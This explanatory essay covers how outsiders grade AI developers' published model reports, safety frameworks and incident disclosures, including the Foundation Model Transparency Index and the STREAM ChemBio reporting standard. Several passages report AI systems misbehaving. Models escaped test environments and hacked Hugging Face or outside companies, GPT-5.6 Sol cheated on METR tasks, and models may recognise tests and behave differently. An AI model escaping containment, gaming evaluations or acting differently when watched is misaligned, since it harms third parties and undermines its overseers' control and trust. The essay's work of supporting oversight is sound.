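# Independent grading of what AI developers publish about evaluations, safety and compute

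## What developers publish and what it means to grade it

In independent grading of AI disclosures, outsiders score what a company has published about its AI models and how it handles their dangers. A disclosure is any information a developer publishes about its models or practices, by choice or because a law requires it. Graders ask the same questions about every developer's disclosures and turn the answers into yes/no marks, percentages or letter grades. Most of the companies they grade build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day and take the most computing power to train. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and some graders add Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

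### The documents

The longest document is usually the model report, which some developers call a model card or system card. Developers publish it with a new model to describe the model and give the results of their tests, and some reports run past a hundred pages. Safety graders care most about the dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these evaluations usually cover advanced cyber threats, some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

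Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, shows the kind of detail that graders examine. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reviews what Anthropic published and notes that the company ran its final rounds of safety tests on the same version of the model that it released. Anthropic tested whether the model could help people with little expertise through the core steps of creating a biological threat, partly with long virology tasks that it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. There were no tests for chemical weapons, internal or external. Graders look for facts like this, which a reader could easily miss in a long report.

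A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangers it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The thresholds cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, and the automation of AI research. A grader can compare a framework with the developer's model reports, which describe what the developer did, and look for tests that it promised but never reported.

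A risk report gives a developer's overall judgement of how much danger its models pose under current safeguards, often including models that only its own staff use. An incident report covers only what went wrong, when it happened, how the developer found out and what it did next. In two well-known disclosures of this kind in July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI software, and Anthropic then reported that its own models had broken into three outside companies.

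Compute figures are the rarest of these disclosures. The basic figure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If a developer publishes it at all, it may be a single line in a model report.

### What the law makes public

Until recently no law required developers to publish any of this. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes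 the March 2026 amendments as aligning the act with California's.

The New York State Senate's final text defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California has the same revenue threshold, which the law firm ZwillGen (2025) uses to separate developers by their duties. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models more widely and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers may sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply.

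| Law | What must be public | What goes only to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework; a report with each new model, including (for large developers) summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two documents | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use |
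| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of the training data; under the Code, shortened frameworks and model reports where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | Technical documentation, on request; reports of serious incidents; under the Code, the full frameworks and model reports |

Developers' public disclosures are less informative than they look. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, a smaller frontier developer's report on a new model only has to include the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The section doesn't specify how detailed these summaries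 must be, so a developer could comply with it and still publish almost nothing useful to readers, while another published a great deal.

New York's wording on frameworks is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of ten topics, from thresholds to the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Whether this difference will matter probably depends on New York's Department of Financial Services, which, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, has broad powers under the amended act to write and enforce rules.

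Neither state requires developers to publish their training compute, which is a little odd, since these laws use training compute to determine which developers they cover. The EU requires developers to record the figure in their technical documentation, but that documentation is for the authorities, not the public.

Most information about incidents is also hidden from the public. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal through which the office receives incident reports and internal-risk summaries. New York exempts both kinds of filing from freedom-of-information requests, and the public will get anonymised, aggregated figures once a year from 2028. New York also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in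 like the one at Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under a separate clause covering models that materially raise catastrophic risk by deceiving their developer to get round its controls. Graders of incident reports will therefore rely mostly on what developers volunteer.

California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Under section 22757.15 of the California code, a large developer that makes such a statement, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, and the leading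 developers have far higher revenue.

Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Graders can therefore at least score how well a developer explains its redactions.

### Why grade the documents at all

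Working out which company tests its models most carefully is tedious because the reports differ in length, order and vocabulary, and a threshold in one company's framework has no exact counterpart in another's. To compare eight developers' dangerous capability tests, the Future of Life Institute had to extract comparable facts from material not written for comparison, which few customers, journalists or legislators will do for themselves.

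Even plain numbers are hard to compare. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide to reporting test results from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with other, similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. The interval for a rival model that gets 87 overlaps with this one, so there may be no statistical reason to rank one above the other. Readers can see this only if the developer has published the interval, or at least the number of questions. A grader can check whether each developer did so and mark down those that didn't.

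The other argument for grading is that developers otherwise judge themselves. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Freedman and Hadfield argue that the companies racing to build these models also evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and choose what the public hears about them, so the public can't tell excellent safety practice from mediocre. Freedman and Hadfield are advocates, campaigning for licensed outside verifiers, but California officials at Cal OES similarly state that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature wrote the same finding into the RAISE Act in nearly the same words, so the two should perhaps be counted as one.

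These are two complaints, and grading addresses the first much better than the second. A common set of questions with published answers does much to help if nobody can compare the documents. If the problem is that developers assess their own work, a grader can check whether a claim is specific and whether the developer has shown evidence for it, but the evidence still comes from the developer. Freedman and Hadfield want people who can investigate beyond the documents, which is a different job from grading them.

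Not every gap in a document is a fault. ISED advises evaluators to be as open as they can, but to withhold methods for breaking a model's safeguards, test questions that contain weapons knowledge, and a good part of any test set that could leak into later models' training data. It suggests sharing more with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public, and the most with the developer. On this view, a fair grader would give credit for a clear account of how the evaluators built and checked a dangerous dataset, without expecting to see the dataset.

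### Grading, testing and auditing

A grader who sees only public text cannot tell whether it is true, or whether a developer left something out through ignorance or concealment. The events of July 2026 show how each can happen. Anthropic's models had broken into the three companies months earlier, but according to Freedman and Hadfield nobody detected it at the time. Anthropic found out when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. A grader scoring Anthropic's incident disclosures in June could not have spotted the omission, which was honest. The OpenAI case may be worse. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried...* (2026) reports that independent researchers later found further incidents which, they say, the company knew about and kept quiet.

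Other kinds of outside work partly overcome this limit, and people often confuse them with grading. The usual umbrella term adds to the confusion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that "third-party assessment" covers outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models and systems. Suppose a developer states in a model report that a new model is no better than a novice at planning virology experiments. A grader checks whether the developer gave the score, described the novices and named the version of the model it tested. A tester gets access to the model and runs virology tasks on it. An auditor checks the developer's records to see whether the test took place as described and whether the report left out other runs with worse results.

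A recent example of testing is Gray Swan's tracker of how AI models behave as agents, that is, when they carry out tasks on their own over many steps. Gray Swan is a security company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University. On December 2, 2026, Whitehead reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differed widely and that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) did worst. Whitehead also noted that most public safety data comes from the developers. Outside testing provides data that doesn't depend on what a company chose to publish, but it doesn't show how a developer uses unreleased models internally or whether it follows its own framework. The tracker is independent in the sense that the developers don't run the tests, but Gray Swan counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its products, as Link (2026)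 writes in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, the company's own announcement.

The investigation at OpenAI came closer to an audit. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to look into the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR, the investigations found that more than 1,000 agents had been involved in escapes from their isolated environments over several months, and that the attack was much larger and more severe than OpenAI had first reported. A grader could have given OpenAI's first account full marks for clarity even though it was badly incomplete. But the researchers were there because OpenAI let them in, and a developer with more to hide might have refused.

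METR has done both kinds of work. Its researchers compared safety frameworks by reading public documents, and they also worked on an internal failure at OpenAI. The name on a report is therefore a poor guide to the kind of work behind it, and it is safer to ask what the outside researchers could see.

Existing grading schemes each cover part of what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores whether companies disclose particular facts, including some about compute, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices. A company that fully discloses a weak safety policy can still get a high mark on the first index, because it measures disclosure.

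## Turning disclosures into indicators

Two people grading a long model report as a whole would probably disagree, so graders break the job into indicators, single questions that each have a stated scoring rule. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good place to see how this works, because its team publishes the rule, the company's answer, the score and the reason for each decision. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products.)

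*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The index scores one flagship model from each of 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company polices that use. Each indicator comes with an invented example of a passing answer and notes on what earns the point.

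### From 23 companies to 1,300 scores

The team wrote the indicators in early 2025, and outside researchers and an advisory board reviewed them. In late April it contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to submit a report on themselves: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team then added six companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The 13 companies are therefore not a fair sample of the industry. Neither Microsoft nor xAI sent a report, but only xAI was scored, and it received one of the two lowest scores.

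The team graded each company's flagship model as of May 2025. It chose the flagships based on their cost, capabilities and effect on society. The scores came out in December, when the models were at least six months old.

Companies had four weeks to answer all 100 indicators and could ask for two more weeks. For the other six companies, the team searched company websites, model reports, code repositories, research papers and regulatory filings. It also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, over the same sources. On average, the agent found material the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant passages, so the team checked all its findings by hand. The humans knew exactly what they were looking for and still overlooked public information on more than a tenth of the indicators, which should worry any grader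 who works by reading.

Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% of them. Many of these decisions were easy, which raised the agreement rate. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows that OpenAI gave no answer on 50 of the 100 indicators for its o3 model, and two graders will rarely disagree about a missing answer. If half of all 1,300 cases were like this, the 138 disagreements fell among the roughly 650 cases that needed judgement, or about one in five of them.

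Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to make a first reply, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Since the final average was 40.69, almost a quarter of it came from this round. Some of the gain presumably came from correcting graders' mistakes, which is a good reason to let companies reply, and some came from new information. But companies whose staff have time to argue will probably do better, and the final score doesn't show how much of it came from arguing. The team finished the scores before one of its members joined Google in October.

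### Who wrote the report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote average 25. The gap probably has two causes. First, a company that writes its own report can disclose facts that no outside searcher could have found, such as an organisation chart with headcounts. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. Second, companies unwilling to write a report are probably more secretive in general.

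Wan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or a change log. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that didn't write their own reports therefore seem to disclose less even where the search method can't matter much, but the gap is far smaller than two to one. This result is only suggestive because the test has just six indicators.

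Replying to the draft scores may also have raised companies' final scores. Of the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek as having replied. Those two averaged 39 points, compared with 18 for the other four. Anthropic finished ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own reports. Still, comparing Meta with OpenAI is safer than comparing either with xAI.

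### A point awarded and a point refused

For example, one indicator in the report on o3 covers risk thresholds. To get the point, a developer must state which harmful outcomes it scores, describe "in general terms" how it computes the scores, and say what would make it block, delay or modify a release. OpenAI pointed to its safety framework, which tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It added that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 below the "High" threshold in all three. The graders found everything the rule required and awarded the point.

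A general description was enough, so an outsider could not necessarily use o3's test results to work out whether the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI quoted its own framework, which says that such decisions also reflect "holistic judgment".

The graders denied OpenAI a point for outside testing before release. To earn it, a developer must name the outside testers, disclose the terms of their work, such as who controls publication of the results, and disclose any payments. OpenAI wrote that it had given early versions of o3 to outside assessors, including the American and British government AI institutes, and listed the subjects that each institute tested. The graders replied that this "does not include the terms of the analysis or information about financial transactions". In their hypothetical example of a passing answer, METR decides whether to publish its results, the company may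 review them first, and neither pays the other. The graders' decision seems right, because a list of testers is much less reassuring if the company can veto what they publish.

OpenAI used nearly the same passage for two other indicators, with different results. One covers the parties that a developer contracts to evaluate risks, and its rule requires statistics on all of them. The graders awarded this point because OpenAI had named two, though a government institute with early access may not count as a contractor. The other indicator covers special access to the model. The graders refused that point because naming two organisations didn't show whether there were more. These decisions seem inconsistent.

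There is a similar problem between companies. OpenAI said it acquires training data from public information on the internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. The graders called this unclear and gave it no point. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic got the point for listing much the same sources, but it also stated that it ran its own web crawler and generated some data internally. Anthropic's answer is a little better, though perhaps not by enough to justify opposite scores. Differences of two or three points between companies probably mean nothing.

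### The 2025 results

| Company | Model | Score | Open weights | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Yes | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | No | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Yes | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | No | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | No | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | No | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | No | Company |
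| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Yes | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Yes | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Yes | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | No | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | No | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | No | Index team |

The average score is 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40 and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives as 41. In places the paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit the average. Most companies scored below the average because the top three pull it up. The median is 35, and the other ten companies average about 30. The 2024 average was 58, but most of the indicators were different.

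Companies disclose least about training data. They earn an average of 15% of the points for disclosing the size, languages, subject matter and availability of their data, and eight of the 13 earn none. They also disclose little about computing power (26%) or about how many people use their models and for what (25%). They do much better on usage rules and release arrangements (69% each). Wan and colleagues point out that companies often have legal or commercial reasons to write about the well-covered subjects anyway.

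Disclosures about testing matter most to safety graders. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. None reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

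Wan and colleagues argue that companies could disclose far more if they chose to, since IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score proves that a company can answer these questions and stay in business, but the broader argument is only partly convincing. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want assurances about training data, and it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million. A company that spends far more to stay ahead of its rivals has more to lose by explaining how it built its model.

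### All or nothing

With yes/no scoring, a partial answer gets the same score as no answer. OpenAI explained how users can send feedback on o3 and admitted that it publishes no summary of that feedback. The indicator requires both the explanation and a summary, so OpenAI scored zero. Another indicator combines five basic facts about a model: the kinds of input it takes, the kinds of output it gives, its size, its components and its architecture. OpenAI's public documentation covers only inputs and outputs, so it scored zero on that indicator too.

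OpenAI gave some answer on 15 of the 65 indicators that it failed. Half a point for each would have raised its score from 35 to 42.5, though other companies would have gained too. But some of these answers deserved no points. OpenAI's only description of how it processes training data was "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". Graders using a finer scale would have to decide whether that deserves a quarter of a point or none, and do so consistently across 13 companies. They already disagree about yes-or-no scores and would presumably disagree more often with more options.

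A compromise is to split a broad indicator into several narrow ones, each still scored yes or no. Five separate indicators for the basic facts would give OpenAI credit for what it published, but would also raise the weight of those facts from one point to five.

### How high to set the bar

Earlier editions gave a point for describing a model's capabilities, even if the description was as vague as "text generation". The 2025 rule requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. OpenAI wrote that o3 was strong at coding, mathematics, science and visual tasks, but did not say which of these it had trained for, so the company did not meet the requirement. The stricter rule is better because praise for a product reveals little about how the company made it.

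An indicator that is very easy or very hard to meet doesn't distinguish between companies. All 13 companies publish terms of use and a change log, and all 13 fail the indicator on test-question overlap, so none of these three indicators affects the ranking. An indicator that every company fails may still be worth keeping, because companies can learn from it what outsiders want to know. Keeping one that every company passes mostly raises the scores.

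The requirement for reproducible tests is more troubling. To get the point on risk tests, a developer must publish code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce the results of all its risk tests, with no exception for dangerous material. A developer that follows ISED's advice to withhold weapons-related test questions therefore loses the point. Only IBM earned it, with a test covering harms such as explicit content, discrimination and leaked personal data, where publishing the prompts is much less risky. A better rule would also accept a description of the withheld material, perhaps with the name of an outside body that had seen it.

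### Credit for saying no

Under some rules, developers can already get credit for giving a reason for not disclosing something. For the indicator on how much developers pay for licensed data, IBM wrote that it pays three suppliers a licence fee and that its contract with a fourth, Webhose, forbids it to discuss payment. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records a full point for this answer. Anthropic replied to the same indicator that the information was proprietary and got no point, because it hadn't claimed that a contract prevented it from answering. Anthropic gave the same or a similar reply on 27 of the 100 indicators.

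The distinction makes some sense because a contract binds the company, while "proprietary" may only mean that it would prefer not to answer. A grader who accepted that reason once would have to accept it everywhere. But companies negotiate their own contracts, so a developer that wanted the point could agree to a confidentiality clause with every supplier and then cite the clauses, which the graders don't ask to see.

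Many rules also give the point to a developer that admits it has nothing to disclose. A company with no whistleblower policy can earn the whistleblower point by stating that it has none. The same applies to bug bounties, risk thresholds and safeguards against misuse. About 30 of the 100 published rules have an exception of this kind, or one for a developer that lacks the information. In principle, a company with almost no safety practices could score about 30 by saying so, which would put it ahead of Alibaba. Awarding these points is defensible in an index of transparency, because readers learn something important from the admission, but it is also the clearest reason not to read the score as a measure of safety.

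Under these exceptions, one fact can also earn several points. IBM stated that it had acquired no new data from human workers for its model. That earned it points on three indicators: the sources of such data, the instructions to the workers, and their pay and conditions. Its statement that it doesn't train on its customers' data earned two more. Writer got full marks on usage data, even though no company gave detailed figures for how much people use its model. Presumably Writer stated that it doesn't have this information, as companies that sell to businesses often did.

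### Open weights and transparency

The five companies with open-weight flagships average 50 points, and the other eight average about 35. Open weights explain only roughly four points of that gap. They earn one point directly, and they make it hard to hide a model's size and architecture. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each got three of the four points for information about the model.

Most of the 15-point gap comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average about 30. Writer came second without releasing its weights, so the index seems to distinguish transparency from releasing weights fairly well. The distinction matters for safety testing. Anyone can download Qwen 3 and test it, but they can't learn from the weights which dangers Alibaba tested for before release, and Alibaba got none of the five points for disclosures about risk.

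## Scoring evaluation results by risk area

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has only five points for disclosures about risk, too few to distinguish a carefully documented biology test from a score reported without any detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a reporting standard with 28 criteria for one kind of test, benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method.) Developers can use STREAM as a checklist while writing a model report, and graders can use it to score the report afterwards.

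STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The omission of uplift studies matters more. McCaslin and colleagues themselves note that many benchmarks are becoming too easy for the best models, and that uplift studies can come closer to measuring the real danger.

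### How STREAM awards points

The criteria fall into six groups. One example from each gives an idea of the level of detail.

| Group | Criteria | Example: needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Whether the test could show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability | The score that would show it, the reason for choosing that score, and when the developer chose it |
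| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The answer format, such as multiple choice | Any change from the method that the test's designer recommends |
| Elicitation | 3 | The prompting, the tools and the number of tries behind each answer | Limits on time or length, and how the developer designed the prompts |
| Model performance | 3 | A margin of error | The number of times the developer ran the test |
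| Baseline | 5 | The number of human participants and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. It gets its own group because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

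To earn half a point, a developer must supply every item in the minimum, and extra detail can't make up for a missing one. For example, a developer gets zero if it explains how it recruited experts for a human baseline (the score of people of stated skill on the same test) but not how many took part. A full point requires the minimum plus "all or most" of the further details, so graders must decide what counts as "most".

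McCaslin and colleagues allow half points, unlike the all-or-nothing transparency index, but treat them as recognition for effort. They think a report needs full marks on all 28 criteria to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. They suggest charting the score for each criterion and don't convert the scores into a letter grade.

Only information in the model report counts. A developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark designers' own paper. This is harsh on a developer that links to good documentation elsewhere, but it means readers and graders don't have to search other documents, where they could easily miss something.

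Three of the authors each drafted a version of the standard, building on an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, and then merged the drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Five people then tried a near-final version on two model reports, and the team clarified the wording that gave these testers trouble. The companies' involvement probably made the standard easier to adopt and somewhat less demanding, since the team changed or removed criteria that people familiar with company testing considered too sensitive. Two of the eight authors work at SecureBio, which makes biology tests that the developers use.

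STREAM handles dangerous details better than the transparency index does. A developer may black out parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, if readers can still see how hard the task is. If it has to leave something out entirely, it can earn the point by stating that it gave the information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body. A developer that follows ISED's advice to withhold weapons-related questions therefore doesn't have to lose marks. However, the outside statement could be vague, or could come from a body that depends on the developer for access.

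### Three real reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM did. Two graders scored most of the tests independently, but only one made the first assessment of Gemini. The three authors then settled disagreements in meetings, sometimes by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so their results provide little evidence of how consistently other people would apply it.

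The scores vary a lot even within one report. The o3 report earned at least half a point on 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but on only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. By the same measure, the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report reached 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report reached 5 of 19.

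All three developers used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments, so their reporting is easy to compare. The scores below are from Reed and colleagues, simplified to yes or no.

| What the report gives | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
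| An example question | No | No | No |
| Enough detail on elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the overall conclusion | No | No | No |

Google published confidence intervals but no human scores, and its rivals did the reverse. Safety risks and trade secrets can't easily explain gaps like these, because in each case a competitor published the same kind of information. Across all their tests, the three reports together earned at least half a point on 16 of 23 criteria, so developers could make much of the improvement by copying each other. The other seven criteria, which include the last three rows of the table, may be harder to meet. For example, a detailed account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors.

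Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was improving but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They disclose that on the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to each question, while Gemini only had to pick one. This difference favors Gemini, and a developer that published the comparison would have to mention it to get full credit.

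OpenAI's o3 report shows how much the answer format can matter. On the easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks one answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have seen no progress. When SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier test had probably reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so it would be unfair to mark OpenAI down for not saying that it used a different one, but OpenAI could have warned readers about the ceiling.

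Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons. It gave no example, so a reader can't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan a project, which imply very different levels of danger. One partly redacted question would have helped a lot.

Newer reports make other criteria more important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company released in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A low score for Fable on a biology test may only show that the safeguards work, so a report needs to label every score with the configuration that produced it.

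Conclusions based on comparisons between models also need care. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These comparisons are useful, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with ever stronger models can hide how capable a model has become in absolute terms. A grader should look for evidence about the reference model in the same report, and for a comparison with people.

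### Cyberattack

McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Most of its criteria apply to those areas too, but some details that matter little in a biology quiz can decide the result of a hacking test.

Cyber results depend on the number of attempts. A model that breaks into a system on 10% of its tries will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, and a developer could correctly publish either figure. The ten-try figure matters to an attacker who can easily retry, and the single-try figure to one whose first failure would trigger an alarm. ISED makes a related point about misuse, where a user may put the same request to a model in hundreds of different ways. A cyber rubric should require developers to state the number of attempts, and the rule for combining them, right beside the score. STREAM puts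 this information under elicitation, where it may end up many pages away from the result.

The safeguards in force matter just as much, because a test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do, while a test without them comes closer to showing what someone who bypassed them could do. STREAM requires developers to name the safeguards and, for full credit, to describe how hard they tried to bypass them. Ideally, developers should publish both scores, because removing safeguards can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

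Finally, a report should describe the target. Breaking into a practice machine with a planted weakness is much easier than getting through a company's network while its security staff are watching. Graders should credit reports that state whether the target had active defenders and up-to-date software, and whether the model received hints or passwords. After the attack on Hugging Face, it also seems reasonable to require developers to explain how they isolated the test and whether the model stayed within the test environment.

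### Automated AI research

For automated research, a grader first needs to know what the tasks were. Fixing a bug in training code and choosing the next experiment are both AI research, but a model that can do the first may be very bad at the second. Developers should describe the tasks, how long they take a skilled person, and how they chose them.

Comparisons between models and people are easy to get wrong. STREAM requires developers to state how much time and what resources the human participants had and, for full credit, how they were motivated. McCaslin and colleagues point out that poorly motivated participants produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In research tasks, unfamiliarity with the code could have the same effect, because a researcher may spend most of a short test reading it and would do much better with another day.

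In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that its own models made the ratings, but the method is risky. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably.

STREAM's rules for automated grading fit this case well. Developers must name the rating model, describe its instructions, and state whether they checked its ratings against human judgements. For full credit, they must also provide an example prompt and report how often the ratings and human judgements agreed. I would add the date of each rating model, because if a company switches rating models between two readings, the switch could explain part of any rise.

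The scoring rule can affect a result even more than the choice of rater. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

Counting cheating as failure gives a lower figure than counting it as success, but neither is obviously right. A model that cheats may also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out can also skew the figure, because the model may cheat more on the tasks it finds hardest. If a developer's safety framework set a threshold at 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it would depend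 on how the cheating runs were counted.

A developer that published only one of these figures, without the rule, could still score well under STREAM. STREAM requires unusual scoring details only for full credit, and only where they apply. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell whether they apply, so leaving them out may not affect the score. For tests in which a model works on its own over many steps, the minimum requirements should include reporting how cheating was treated, and a developer that saw no cheating should have to say so.

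### Loss of control

A model can behave well in a test for loss of control because it has recognised the test. Good behaviour in even a well-documented test therefore provides little reassurance without evidence about whether the model recognised it.

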